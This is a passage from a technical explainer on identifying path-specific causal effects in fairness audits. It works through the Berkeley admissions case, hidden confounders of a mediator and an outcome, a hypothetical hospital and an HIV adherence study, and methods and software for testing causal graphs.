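If both conditional terms had A = 1, the sum over m and u would reduce to P(Y = 1 | A = 1), the women's admission rate. Because the two terms use different values of A, the sum does not reduce to a quantity that can be computed from the records, and two models can match the records exactly but give different values for the effect.

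Chiappa and Gillam suggest that an auditor could still learn the missing terms by fitting a model that includes the hidden variable. The resulting estimate would depend on the form the auditor chose for that variable, and other forms could fit the records just as well but give a different effect.

Recording more variables sometimes helps. A university can record state of residence, which Kruskal suspected was the hidden cause and which sex does not affect. Comparing applicants from the same state would remove this link between department and admission, and if no other hidden cause linked them, the two would be in separate districts again. This does not work if sex affects the extra variable. For example, a mathematics test score that depends on sex and affects both department and admission would be a recanting witness, because one path from it to admission goes through department and another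 does not.

Steen and Vansteelandt describe a less obvious remedy, which leaves the hidden cause of M and Y in place. Suppose sex affects the choice of department only through L, the number of mathematics courses an applicant took at school. The graph then has A → L → M in place of A → M. The districts are L on its own and M with Y. The path through department now enters from A at L, so only the direct path enters the district that contains M and Y. The nested average is

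E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_l P(Y = 1 | A = 1, l) × P(l | A = 0)

Department does not appear in this formula. But the graph also assumes that school courses affect admission only through department, and that they share no hidden cause with department or admission. The first assumption would be hard to defend at Berkeley, because admissions committees read transcripts.

### A hidden cause that experiments would miss

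To decide whether to draw M ↔ Y, an auditor needs to do more than ask whether anything affects both variables among men and whether anything does among women. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) show this in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* with an example about ivermectin, a treatment for river blindness, and two groups of people from the same area.

One group was in a trial that assigned ivermectin at random, and its members could visit a clinic that treated side effects in the eye. The other group was not in the trial and had no clinic, but could buy the drug in local shops. Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care. Outside the trial, this willingness affected vision only by influencing who took ivermectin, because there was no further treatment to accept. In the trial, it affected who accepted treatment at the clinic, and therefore who kept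 their sight, but not who took ivermectin.

Here A is being in the trial, M is taking ivermectin and Y is poor vision. Willingness never affects both M and Y within the same group, so an experiment that assigned both the group and the drug at random would show no sign of a hidden common cause. But willingness links M(0), the drug choice someone would make outside the trial, with Y(1, m), that person's vision in the trial. The direct effect is therefore not identified, and an auditor who left out the two-headed arrow would get the wrong answer.

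The same thing could happen in a fairness audit. Suppose ambition affects which department men choose but not how committees judge them, while among women it doesn't affect the choice but committees react to it in interviews. An auditor who looked at each sex separately would find no common cause, but the split between direct and indirect effects would still be wrong. This is a more practical reason to worry about cross-world independence than Andrews and Didelez's knee-surgery example. When drawing the graph, an auditor should ask whether anything affects the mediator in one group and the outcome in the other.

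### Two inputs that share a hidden cause

Suppose a lender's program uses home address (M1) and occupation (M2), and ethnicity affects both. The auditor forbids the path through address and allows the one through occupation. Family wealth, which nobody recorded, affects where people live and what work they do, so the graph contains M1 ↔ M2.

Erasing A leaves one district with both inputs and another with the lending decision. The forbidden path enters the inputs' district through address, and the allowed path enters it through occupation. This makes the inputs' district a recanting district, so the effect through address alone is not identified, even if the auditor has the program's code and every input, because the missing information is about the applicants.

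Suppose the lender approves only people who have both a favoured address and a salaried job. Half of the applicants would have a favoured address if they belonged to the minority, and half would have a salaried job if they belonged to the majority. To compute the effect through address, the auditor has to know what share of applicants would meet both conditions, which could be anywhere from none to half. The records show how address and occupation are related within each group, but not how the address a person would have as a minority applicant is related to the occupation the same person would have as a majority applicant.

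The size of the problem depends on how the program combines its inputs. If the outcome were a score that added some points for address and some for occupation, the average points for each would be enough to compute the effect, despite the hidden cause. An auditor with access to the program can check whether it adds points this way. Even if it does, a check based on the graph alone would still fail.

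Other effects in the same graph are identified without this extra condition. If the auditor forbids both inputs, all the paths into their district have the same label, and the average needed is

E[Y(0, M1(1), M2(1))] = Σ E[Y | A = 0, m1, m2] × P(m1, m2 | A = 1)

The direct effect is also identified, because the direct path enters the district that contains only the decision. Grouping the mediators therefore works in the Standard Fairness Model even when hidden causes link them.

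### An effect that survives a hidden cause

A path-specific effect can sometimes be computed from the data even when a mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause. In a hypothetical example, a hospital refuses surgery to some patients. A is 1 for patients from an ethnic minority, L is 1 for poor health at the first visit, M is 1 for missing a later appointment, and Y is 1 for a refusal. Each variable can affect all those listed after it. Frailty, which the chart does not record, affects both health at the first visit and the surgeon's decision, so the graph contains L ↔ Y. The auditor wants to know how much ethnicity affects refusals through missed appointments alone, along the path A → M → Y. Perhaps the hospital schedules appointments at times that are harder for minority patients to attend.

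Removing A leaves L and Y in one district and M in another. The chosen path first enters the district of M. The other three paths, A → Y, A → L → Y and A → L → M → Y, first enter the district of L and Y. There is no recanting district and no two-headed arrow touches A, so the effect is identified.

The auditor can derive the formula in three steps. The nested average lets M respond to A = 1 and holds everything else at A = 0. Summing over the possible values of L and M gives

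E[Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0)))] = Σ E[Y(0, l, m) × 1{L(0) = l} × 1{M(1, l) = m}]

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. M shares no hidden cause with L or Y, so its term separates from theirs:

= Σ E[Y(0, l, m) | L(0) = l] × P(L(0) = l) × P(M(1, l) = m)

Nothing hidden affects A, so the records supply each of these terms:

= Σ E[Y | A = 0, l, m] × P(m | A = 1, l) × P(l | A = 0)

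Frailty does not prevent the effect from being computed, because L and Y keep the same value of A throughout. The term E[Y | A = 0, l, m] mixes the effect of recorded health with that of frailty, so it does not measure what would happen if someone changed a patient's health. But the auditor never changes L, so recorded health and frailty keep the same relationship they have among actual majority patients.

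Suppose the records show the following:

| Health at first visit | Share of majority patients | Majority patients who miss the appointment | Minority patients who miss it | Majority patients refused after attending | Majority patients refused after missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (L = 0) | 60% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Poor (L = 1) | 40% | 50% | 70% | 30% | 70% |

The refusal rates follow the rule E[Y | A = 0, l, m] = 0.2 + 0.1l + 0.4m. With majority patients' attendance, the overall refusal rate is 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 39.2%. With minority patients' attendance at each level of health, it is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 47.2%. The effect along A → M → Y is therefore eight percentage points. Multiplying the effects along the path gives the same result, since being from the minority raises the chance of a missed appointment by 0.2 at each level of health, a missed appointment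 raises the chance of refusal by 0.4, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

The same auditor cannot compute the direct effect, because A → Y and A → L → Y enter the same district. The auditor also cannot compute the effect along all paths through missed appointments, because that effect includes A → L → M → Y but not A → L → Y, which makes L a recanting witness. This is a serious limitation for an audit meant mainly to determine whether surgeons treat minority patients differently.

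In a regression of refusals on ethnicity, health and missed appointments, the coefficient on ethnicity does not isolate the direct effect, even when all the equations are linear, as Shpitser explains. Suppose minority status and frailty both worsen recorded health. Among patients with the same poor health score, minority patients will then tend to be less frail, because their status already accounts for part of the score. The coefficient on ethnicity combines this difference in frailty with any difference in how surgeons treat the patients, so it will usually differ from zero even if the surgeons ignore ethnicity.

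### HIV treatment in Nigeria

The graph in the hospital example comes from medicine. Miles, Shpitser and colleagues used it in *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy in the Nigeria PEPFAR* (2014) to find out why some combinations of HIV drugs controlled the virus better than others. One possible reason was adherence, meaning whether patients took their drugs as prescribed. The study used records of 48,345 adults who began treatment between 2004 and 2010 on one of five combinations.

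The same check applies here, although A is the drug combination and this is not a fairness audit. L combines laboratory signs of toxicity with adherence during the first six months. M is adherence over the next six months, which Miles and colleagues estimated from pharmacy refills, and Y is failure to control the virus. Genetic differences between patients or between viruses could affect both toxicity and treatment failure, so L and Y share a hidden cause. Miles and colleagues also adjusted for patients' characteristics before treatment, such as age and viral load, and allowed these to share hidden causes with L and Y.

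An experiment to measure the effect along A → M → Y would give every patient the same drugs but have some follow the pill count and meal rules of another combination. Any difference in treatment failure between the two groups would come from how easy the schedule was to follow.

A tenofovir-based combination worked better than one based on zidovudine (AZT), and the path through later adherence explained about 10% of the difference. Miles and colleagues also compared the zidovudine combination with the least effective one, which contained tenofovir and nevirapine. The zidovudine combination did better overall, but its advantage would have been about 10% larger without the adherence path.

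Miles and colleagues warn against relying on the largest shares, 28% and −66%, which involved a combination based on stavudine. Stavudine has toxic effects that the clinics did not measure, and the hidden causes of treatment failure probably influence this toxicity too. If the toxicity also changes how well patients adhere, it links M to Y, and all three variables fall into one district. The effect is then no longer identified, because this one variable was not measured.

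Missing data are a separate weakness. Only 9,931 patients had complete records, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical predictions. When they used only the complete records, the drug combinations ranked differently by effectiveness. The effect also leaves out adherence in the first six months, so it may understate how much adherence matters. Miles and colleagues caution that the effect cannot substitute for the full indirect effect through adherence, which could have the opposite sign.

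The method also requires that M share no hidden cause with the other variables. This requirement could fail if a trait such as conscientiousness affected both later adherence and a patient's general health. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) allows hidden causes of all the variables if the records contain suitable proxies for those causes.

### Hidden causes of the protected attribute

A hidden common cause of A and a mediator M, drawn as a two-headed arrow between them, causes a different failure. In the COMPAS example, this cause could be where a family settled. The graph then contains both A → M and A ↔ M, which Avin and colleagues call a "bow-arc".

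Erasing A also erases the two-headed arrow, so M and Y are in separate districts and there is no conflict at step 4. Step 5 fails because part of the racial difference in criminal records is not an effect of race. The total effect and the natural direct and indirect effects are therefore not identified. Assigning A at random would solve this problem, but it would not help with a hidden cause of M and Y. Nobody can assign race at random, so the auditor has to measure the hidden cause and treat it as a confounder.

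Part of the audit still works if nothing hidden affects Y. The gap in outcomes between Black and white defendants with the same record is still a valid measure of the direct effect at that record. But the auditor does not know how to average these gaps over everyone, because that depends on the records people would have had if they were all of one race. The auditor can still average over the members of one group, since their actual records are known. The direct part in Zhang and Bareinboim's formula does this for the group with A = 1, so it is still correct, but their indirect and spurious parts are not. At Berkeley, the advantage of 7.1 points would still be correct as an average over the men who applied, but not over all applicants.

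### Effects within subgroups

*A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson, 2019) shows that an effect can be identified for the whole population but not within a subgroup. This can happen in the scholarship example if ability affects both department and who wins a scholarship, while family wealth affects both who wins a scholarship and admission. The direct effect for applicants as a whole is still identified, because the auditor can leave the scholarship out of the analysis.

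Among scholarship holders, however, ability and wealth are no longer independent. Someone from a poor family who won a scholarship probably has high ability. This dependence connects department with admission, so the direct effect for scholarship holders is not identified. An auditor who reports results for a subgroup should therefore keep the variable that defines it in the graph and repeat the check. Malinsky and colleagues give a complete procedure for this.

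### Software

Using software is safer for large graphs. Most packages handle total effects, but Robins and colleagues describe a way to use the same algorithm for path-specific effects. The auditor replaces each arrow out of A with a copy of A, so that A → Y becomes A → A_Y → Y and A → M becomes A → A_M → M. For the direct effect, the auditor then sets A_Y to 1 and A_M to 0. If two paths that start with the same arrow have different labels, no setting of the copies can separate them, and the effect is not identified.

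Otherwise the auditor asks the program for the effect of setting all the copies at once. In real records the copies always have the same value, so the auditor must also check that no district in the resulting formula depends on copies set to different values. Without this check, the graph with M ↔ Y would wrongly pass.

These tools cover different parts of the work:

| Tool | What it covers |
|---|---|
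| causaleffect (R) | Decides whether a total effect is identified when there are hidden causes, and gives the formula. |
| Ananke (Python) | Does the same for total effects and can also estimate them. |
| cfid (R) | Checks probabilities that combine several counterfactual worlds. It can handle path-specific effects if the user writes out the terms, such as the probability that Y(1, m) = 1 and M(0) = m. |
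| DoWhy (Python) | Covers total effects and natural direct and indirect effects, but not an arbitrary choice of paths. |
| faircause (R) | Estimates the direct, indirect and spurious parts under the Standard Fairness Model. It assumes that the model is correct. |

Users of cfid should request identification from observational data. The default setting assumes that experimental results are also available, so it could report an effect as identifiable even though the effect fails step 5.

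## Why a hidden common cause of mediator and outcome defeats the calculation

If the Berkeley graph includes M ↔ Y, the direct and indirect effects fail the check in the previous section. An auditor who applied the usual formula anyway could get a completely wrong answer. Two universities could have identical records and identical results in every experiment on sex and the mediator, even though the disparity was entirely direct at one and entirely indirect at the other.

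### Two universities with the same records

Each of these invented universities has a north campus and a south campus, and half of its applicants live in the north and half in the south. A is the applicant's sex (1 for women), and no hidden variable affects it. M is the campus the applicant chooses (1 for north, 0 for south). U is the applicant's home region, coded the same way, which is unrelated to sex and which nobody recorded. Y is 1 if the university rejects the applicant, so a positive effect of A is a disadvantage to women.

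In Model 1, everyone applies to the nearer campus, and the university rejects any woman who does so:

M = U

Y = 1 if A = 1 and M = U; otherwise Y = 0

In Model 2, men apply to the nearer campus and women to the farther one, and the university rejects any woman who applies to the farther one:

M = U if A = 0; M = 1 − U if A = 1

Y = 1 if A = 1 and M ≠ U; otherwise Y = 0

The table works through every case. The rows marked "woman at the man's campus" give Y(1, M(0)).

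| Home region | Applicant | Campus, Model 1 | Decision, Model 1 | Campus, Model 2 | Decision, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Man | North | Admit | North | Admit |
| North | Woman | North | Reject | South | Reject |
| North | Woman at the man's campus | North | Reject | North | Admit |
| South | Man | South | Admit | South | Admit |
| South | Woman | South | Reject | North | Reject |
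| South | Woman at the man's campus | South | Reject | South | Admit |

The records look the same in both models. Half of the men and half of the women apply to each campus, and the university admits every man and rejects every woman.

Even a researcher who could assign both sex and campus at random could not tell the two models apart. Under Model 1, women would be rejected if they were assigned to the nearer campus, and under Model 2 if they were assigned to the farther one. In both cases, each campus would reject half of its women and none of its men.

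But Y(1, M(0)) is 1 for every applicant in Model 1 and 0 for every applicant in Model 2. The total effect of being a woman is 100 percentage points in both models, but it is entirely direct in Model 1 and entirely indirect in Model 2.

This proves that the effects are not identified, even from the results of every possible experiment on A and M. Any formula that uses only this information must give the same answer for both universities, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

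The usual formula for the average of Y(1, M(0)), called the mediation formula, gives:

Σ_m P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0) = 100% × 50% + 100% × 50% = 100%

It therefore gives a direct effect of 100 points and an indirect effect of zero for both universities, which is correct for Model 1 and completely wrong for Model 2. With a large dataset, the confidence interval would be very narrow in both cases.

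In Model 2, sex changes every applicant's campus. Northern women go south and southern women go north, and the two movements cancel out, so men and women choose the two campuses in equal proportions. The formula's answer also looks reasonable, because sex seems to have no influence on campus and so no effect could travel along that path. But the totals don't show whether the people whose mediator responds strongly to A are also the people whose outcome responds strongly to the mediator, and Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the size of a path-specific effect depends on this.

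Real disparities are rarely this extreme, but the problem also arises in less extreme cases. If a share p of applicants followed Model 2 and the rest followed Model 1, the records would not change, but the direct effect would be 100 × (1 − p) points, which could be anything from 0 to 100.

These figures take the men's choices of campus as the baseline. If the auditor starts from the women's choices, the disparity is entirely direct in both models, because neither university would reject a man at either campus. That result is specific to this example, and if the sexes swapped roles, the split that starts from the women's choices would be the one nobody could compute.

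A direct effect of zero also does not show that the university in Model 2 treats men and women alike. The university's rule would reject a woman who applied to the farther campus and admit a man who did the same. The direct effect does not reflect this difference because men never apply there.

### How controlling for the mediator creates a bias

The formula fails in Model 2 because it compares men and women at the same campus. Every man who applies to the north campus lives in the north, and every woman who applies there lives in the south. The auditor needs to know how the north campus would treat northern women, but has records only of how it treats southern women.

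The same thing happens, usually in a milder form, whenever A and a hidden cause both affect the mediator. The two may be unrelated among applicants as a whole but become related among people with the same value of M, like minority status and frailty in the hospital example. Statisticians call this "explaining away", or collider bias. The second name comes from the two arrows that collide at the variable the analyst holds fixed.

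If a hidden cause of the mediator also affects the outcome, a regression that controls for the mediator can show discrimination where there is none or hide discrimination that exists.

Randomizing A does not prevent this. In Steen and Vansteelandt's example, a job-search study, researchers randomly invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips, but they did not randomize who found a job. People who were more depressed at the start may have been less likely to find work and more likely to be depressed later. The researchers therefore had to adjust for earlier depression and other factors, such as previous occupation and financial strain, to estimate how much of the benefit came through employment.

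### Kruskal's reply to the Berkeley analysis

William Kruskal raised this problem in an exchange with Peter Bickel about Berkeley admissions, published in the 1977 book *Statistics and Public Policy*. Bhadane and colleagues recount that Kruskal showed by example how a hidden common cause of department and admission, such as state of residence, could make the original analysis incorrect.

A university with two departments illustrates the point. (The numbers are invented and are not Kruskal's.) It receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each sex live in the state. Women and state residents are both more likely than others to choose history:

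| Department | Men from the state | Men from elsewhere | Women from the state | Women from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 200 | 50 | 450 | 300 |
| Engineering | 300 | 450 | 50 | 200 |

Suppose that both departments prefer applicants from elsewhere, perhaps because those applicants pay higher fees, and discriminate against women. Each department admits 60% of men from elsewhere and 20% of men from the state. For women, the rates are 52% and 12%, so being a woman lowers an applicant's chance of admission by eight percentage points, wherever she is from.

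Now suppose instead that both departments prefer state residents and ignore sex. Each admits 60% of applicants from the state and 20% of those from elsewhere. An auditor who doesn't know where anyone lives would see these admission rates:

| Department | Men, if committees mark women down | Women, if committees mark women down | Men, if committees ignore sex | Women, if committees ignore sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
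| History | 28% | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Engineering | 44% | 44% | 36% | 28% |
| Both | 40% | 32% | 40% | 40% |

When the committees mark women down, the records look much like Berkeley's. Women have a lower admission rate overall, but there is no gap within either department, and most women apply to the department that admits fewer people. The mediation formula gives a direct effect of zero and an indirect effect of −8 points, but the true values are the reverse. Neither department is harder to get into for any given applicant. History admits fewer people only because more of its applicants come from the state.

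The gap within departments disappears because women in each department are more likely than men to come from elsewhere. State residents make up 80% of the men and 60% of the women in history, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women in engineering. A man who chooses history is probably from the state, whereas many women choose it wherever they live. The 20-point difference in residency gives women an advantage of 40% × 20% = 8 points, which exactly offsets the penalty.

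When the committees ignore sex and prefer state residents, the same difference in residence makes women's admission rate eight points lower than men's in both departments. An auditor would wrongly report discrimination. The formula gives a direct effect of −8 points and an indirect effect of +8 points, although both are zero. A regression of admission on sex and department is wrong in the same way, with a coefficient on sex of zero for the committees that discriminate and −8 points for those that do not.

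The exact cancellation in this example would be a coincidence in real life. Kruskal's objection does not show that Berkeley discriminated, since a hidden cause could equally have made the committees look worse than they were. But the lack of a gap within departments is much weaker evidence of fair treatment than it appears. Bhadane and colleagues call the assumption of no hidden common cause unrealistic and conclude that, without it, the available data leave the fairness of the Berkeley decisions "undecidable".

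Many accounts of the Berkeley case leave out the hidden common cause. For example, *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) equates comparing admission rates within departments with considering only the direct path. That is correct if the mediator and outcome have no hidden common cause (M ↔ Y), but not otherwise. Although Judea Pearl has cited the exchange between Kruskal and Bickel in two books, Bhadane and colleagues know of no later work on the Berkeley example that deals with the hidden cause, and they note that Pearl's own analysis assumes the common causes are observed.

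### What an experiment on the mediator would fix

A hidden cause of M and Y creates two problems that need different remedies. The first is ordinary confounding. Applicants who chose a department differ from those who did not, so its records do not show what would happen if someone else assigned applicants to departments. The second is a cross-world failure. Nobody can observe both which department an applicant would choose as a man and how the same applicant would fare there as a woman.

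Assigning departments at random removes ordinary confounding. At the university that marks women down, half of the applicants to each department would then be state residents. Both departments would admit 40% of men and 32% of women, showing the eight-point penalty. Weighting the women's new rates by the men's original choices gives the correct average of Y(1, M(0)), which is 32%.

The same procedure fails at the universities with two campuses. After random assignment, each campus rejects 50% of women, so weighting these rates by the men's choices also gives 50%. The true figure is 100% in Model 1 and 0% in Model 2. The mediation formula gave the correct figure for one of the universities when applied to ordinary records, but it gives the wrong figure for both when applied to perfect experimental data.

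As Shpitser notes, combining the results of two randomized experiments like this still requires cross-world independence, which both models violate. The campus each applicant would choose as a man would always reject that applicant as a woman in Model 1 and always admit her in Model 2.

The auditor cannot tell from the experiments whether combining them is safe. Women's results are the same in both departments at the university that marks them down (32%) and at both campuses in the other two models (50%). Yet department does not affect anyone's chances, while campus decides the outcome for every woman. Combining the experiments gives the right answer if the hidden cause and the mediator contribute additively to the outcome and nothing else links the two worlds. It can give a badly wrong answer if the mediator's effect depends on the hidden cause, and the auditor cannot check whether it does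 while that cause is unrecorded.

A cross-world failure can also occur without ordinary confounding. In the ivermectin example, randomizing the drug would give the same rates of poor vision as those in the records. An auditor might take this agreement as proof that there was no hidden cause, and would still get the direct effect wrong.

Recording the hidden cause can solve both problems. If the files included home region, the auditor would see that women apply to the nearer campus in Model 1 and the farther one in Model 2. However, the records in Model 2 would still contain no women who applied to the nearer campus, which is the case the auditor needs. To find out how the university would treat such women, the auditor would have to assign women to campuses and record their home regions.

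### What the auditor can still report

The auditor can still estimate the total effect, and how A changes the distribution of the mediator M, because nothing hidden affects A. If someone can experiment on M, the auditor can also estimate the controlled direct effect, which compares men and women after assigning them all to the same department.

| Effect | From records, if nothing hidden affects A | From experiments on A and M |
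|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Yes | Yes |
| Controlled direct effect | No, only a range | Yes |
| Natural direct and indirect effects | No | No, unless the auditor adds assumptions |

In both Model 1 and Model 2, the controlled direct effect is 50 points at each campus, so an auditor can conclude that both universities take sex into account. But this effect is not a share of the total effect, so an auditor who subtracted it from 100 and called the remaining 50 points indirect would be wrong about both universities.

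An auditor usually cannot assign real applicants to departments at random, but could submit fictitious applications with randomly varied names and departments, as researchers have done with résumés and employers. The auditor would have to invent the applicants' other characteristics, including where they live, and the results could depend on those choices. If all the fictitious applicants in Model 1 had northern addresses, the gap between men and women would be 100 points at the north campus and zero at the south campus, instead of 50 at each. Varying the addresses as well would reveal the university's rule, but only if the auditor had already thought of home region as a possible hidden cause.

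## Testing the assumed graph

The formulas in the previous sections all depend on the auditor being right to leave certain arrows out of the graph. The auditor can test some of these omissions against the records, because a missing arrow often implies that two variables are unrelated among people who have the same values of certain other variables. Other omissions can't be tested with the records, and in most audits these include the omission of M ↔ Y, the arrow for a hidden common cause of M and Y.

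### What a missing arrow implies

One of the earlier Berkeley graphs included L, the number of mathematics courses an applicant took at school. Its arrows are A → L, L → M, M → Y, A → Y and M ↔ Y, and it made the direct effect computable despite the hidden cause. Since it has no arrow from sex (A) to department (M), A and M should be conditionally independent given L, meaning that men and women who took the same number of courses should choose departments in the same proportions.

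To find such independences, an auditor traces every route between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Comparing only people with the same value of a variable, or "fixing" it, closes a route through that variable unless the variable is a collider, where two arrowheads on the route meet. A route through a collider is closed unless the auditor fixes the collider or something it affects. If every route between two variables is closed, they must be independent. Here, fixing L closes A → L → M, and A → Y ← M and A → Y ↔ M are already closed because Y is a collider on both.

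The graph also has no arrow from courses (L) to admission (Y), but no independence test can check this. Conditioning on department (M) blocks the path L → M → Y but opens L → M ↔ Y, so courses and admission can be related even if the committees never read a transcript.

Suppose that among applicants with four mathematics courses, 60% of the men but only 45% of the women chose engineering. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the graph is wrong, but the test does not show how to correct it. Sex may affect the choice in some other way, which would add the edge A → M. Or an interest in science may affect both courses and department, which would add L ↔ M. With either correction, the direct effect is no longer identified.

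The R package dagitty lists these tests automatically. In an example from *Package {dagitty}* (Textor, van der Zander and Ankan, 2023), the graph is x → m → y, and the function `impliedConditionalIndependencies` returns one independence, between x and y given m. If the user marks m as unrecorded, the function returns none. For the Berkeley graph, it would return only the independence between A and M given L.

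Another function, `localTests`, checks the list against the data. Users can choose a test for categorical or numerical data and skip tests that condition on many variables, which Textor and colleagues warn can be very unreliable. Users can also set how much dependence to tolerate, because even a trivial dependence is statistically significant in a file with a million rows.

*Environmental Noise Exposure and Sleep Habits among Children*, a Spanish study, tested 165 independences implied by its graph and found four p-values below 0.05, all above 0.04. Chance alone would produce about eight. The correlations were also weak, so the researchers kept their graph. Such a result is less reassuring when the sample is small, because the tests can miss real dependence.

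### How many failures are too many

With dozens of tests, some will fail even if the graph is right, and the expected number is hard to know because the error rates of the tests vary with the data. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, deal with this by comparing the graph with scrambled versions of itself:

1. Test every independence that the graph implies between a variable and those it does not affect, fixing its direct causes. Count the failures.
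2. Shuffle the variable names at random while leaving the pattern of arrows alone, and count the failures again. Repeat this many times.
3. Calculate the share of shuffled graphs with as few failures as the original, or fewer. Reject the original if this share is above 5%.

The shuffled graphs make a fair comparison because they imply the same number of independences as the auditor's graph, with conditioning sets of the same sizes. The share of shuffled graphs that fit the data at least as well as the auditor's is a p-value. A small p-value favours the auditor's graph because the null hypothesis is that this graph is no better than a random one.

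The method also calculates what fraction of the shuffled graphs imply exactly the same independences as the auditor's graph. If more than 5% do, independence tests cannot distinguish the auditor's graph from random ones, so passing them is only weak evidence for the graph. Eulig and colleagues call a graph that passes both checks "corroborated (but not verified)".

They tried the method on three real datasets with widely accepted graphs, about proteins in immune cells, car fuel consumption and cloud software performance. The graphs failed 8%, 50% and 22% of their tests. A cutoff of 5% failures would have ruled out all three, but each graph did significantly better than its shuffled versions.

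DoWhy includes the method as `falsify_graph`. PyWhy's *Falsification of User-Given Directed Acyclic Graphs* tries it on a five-variable graph that is missing one true arrow and has one false arrow. The graph fails two of its 11 tests. In one run, it does better than only 85% of 20 shuffled graphs, so the program rejects it. In a later run on the same data, it does better than all 20, and the program does not reject it. Five variables have only 120 possible orderings, so an auditor with a graph this small should use all of them.

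A path-specific audit can depend on a single arrow, so it isn't enough for the assumed graph to do better than random graphs. A graph of twenty variables could pass that test easily and still lack the arrow from race to the decision, so the auditor should also look at the individual tests that involve A, M and Y. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) introduces a newer method that uses extreme events instead, and casts doubt on graphs in which a mild anomaly would have to cause a severe one.

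### Verma constraints

A graph with hidden causes can restrict the data even when it implies no independence. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl described an example in 1990, and such restrictions are now called Verma constraints. *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives a systematic way to find them.

The hospital example, in which frailty is a hidden cause of recorded health (L) and refusal of surgery (Y), can show how they work. Suppose the hospital claims that ethnicity (A) and recorded health affect refusals only through missed appointments (M). This removes the arrows A → Y and L → Y. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, study a graph of this shape. It implies no conditional independence, but for each value m the sum

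Σ_l P(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l, M = m) × P(L = l | A = a)

must be the same for a = 0 and a = 1. The sum is the refusal rate that group a would have if all its members had the same attendance. Frailty is equally common in both groups, because nothing hidden affects ethnicity. If only attendance and frailty affect refusals, the two rates must match.

Suppose half of each group is frail, and surgeons refuse 60% of the frail patients who attend and none of the others who attend. Among majority patients, 60% of the frail and 20% of the rest have poor recorded health. Among minority patients, the figures are 80% and 40%. The records then show:

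| | Majority patients | Minority patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share with poor recorded health | 40% | 60% |
| Refused after attending, poor health | 45% | 40% |
| Refused after attending, good health | 20% | 15% |
| Weighted average | 30% | 30% |

An auditor who compared patients with the same recorded health would think surgeons favoured the minority by five percentage points. The weighted averages correctly show no difference. If the surgeons did refuse minority patients five points more often, the rates at each level of health would be equal, but the weighted averages would be 30% and 35%.

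A gap between the averages contradicts the hospital's claim but does not prove that surgeons are biased. They might be responding to the health score in the chart, which would put the arrow L → Y back in the graph. If the averages match, that also counts against a hidden cause of both attendance and refusals. Bhattacharya and Nabi prove this assuming that no effects cancel exactly.

### Why three variables are not enough

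Most audits have no missing arrow to test. When A → M, A → Y and M → Y are all in the graph, every pair of variables is adjacent, so the graph implies no independence. An auditor can write any distribution of the three variables as

P(A) × P(M | A) × P(Y | A, M)

which is exactly what the graph without hidden causes allows. It therefore fits every possible set of records, including records from a process in which a hidden cause affects M and Y. No test on A, M and Y alone can detect M ↔ Y, however many people are in the file. The two invented universities with identical records were an example of this.

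For this graph, dagitty lists no implied independences. Every shuffled version also implies none, so the permutation method would classify the graph as impossible to falsify. An auditor who reports that such a graph "passed all its tests" would mislead readers, because there were no independences to test.

### Using information from outside the file

If the graph has neither A → Y nor M ↔ Y, the protected attribute and the outcome are independent given the mediator. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, turn this into a test that can also adjust for many recorded characteristics. A failure means that there is a direct effect, a hidden cause of M and Y, or both. This is ambiguous in an ordinary audit, where the auditor is trying to find out whether there is a direct effect. If the auditor already knows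 there is none, a failure points to a hidden cause.

A period of blind review can provide this knowledge. At the invented university that marks women down by eight points, women and men were admitted at the same rates, 28% in history and 44% in engineering. Suppose the university hides applicants' sex from the committees for a year and nothing else changes. Women's rates rise to 36% and 52%, while men's stay the same. Sex cannot directly affect these decisions, so the new gap reveals a hidden cause. When the committees see applicants' sex again, women's rates fall by eight points. That fall is the direct effect, which the original comparison missed.

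This test works only if the committees cannot infer sex, for example from the wording of a reference letter. The hidden cause must also act the same way in both periods. A committee that reacts to ambition only in women cannot do so during blind review, so the blind year would not reveal that problem.

Another approach uses what economists call an instrument, a variable that influences the mediator but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose engineering recruiters visit schools chosen by lottery. If department and admission share no hidden cause, then among applicants of the same sex in the same department, a visit should be unrelated to admission. If skill affects both department choice and admission, the engineering applicants from unvisited schools will tend to be more skilled, because they applied without encouragement, and the committee will admit them at a higher rate.

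Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs developed a test of this kind in *Testing Identification in Mediation and Dynamic Treatment Models* (2024). The test checks the instrument and the absence of hidden causes together, so a failure could also mean that the visits helped applicants in some other way. They note that natural direct and indirect effects need somewhat stronger conditions than the test covers.

Negative controls are variables that should show no effect unless a hidden cause is at work. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) describes a study that linked *E. coli* to slightly more diarrhoea. The researchers found a similar increase in respiratory symptoms, the negative control, suggesting that confounding explained at least part of the original association.

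In the hospital audit, poor housing might affect both attendance and the surgeon's decision. Missing an appointment cannot cause storm damage to a patient's home the following winter, but poor housing makes such damage more likely. If patients who missed appointments later had more storm damage than similar patients who attended, the auditor should suspect a hidden cause related to housing, but would still need to ask whether housing influences surgeons. Finding no difference would be evidence against poor housing as a common cause, but only weak evidence about conscientiousness, which has no obvious link to storm damage. *Multiply Robust Causal Inference with Double Negative Control Adjustment* (2018) advises choosing a control that shares the hidden causes the analyst is worried about.

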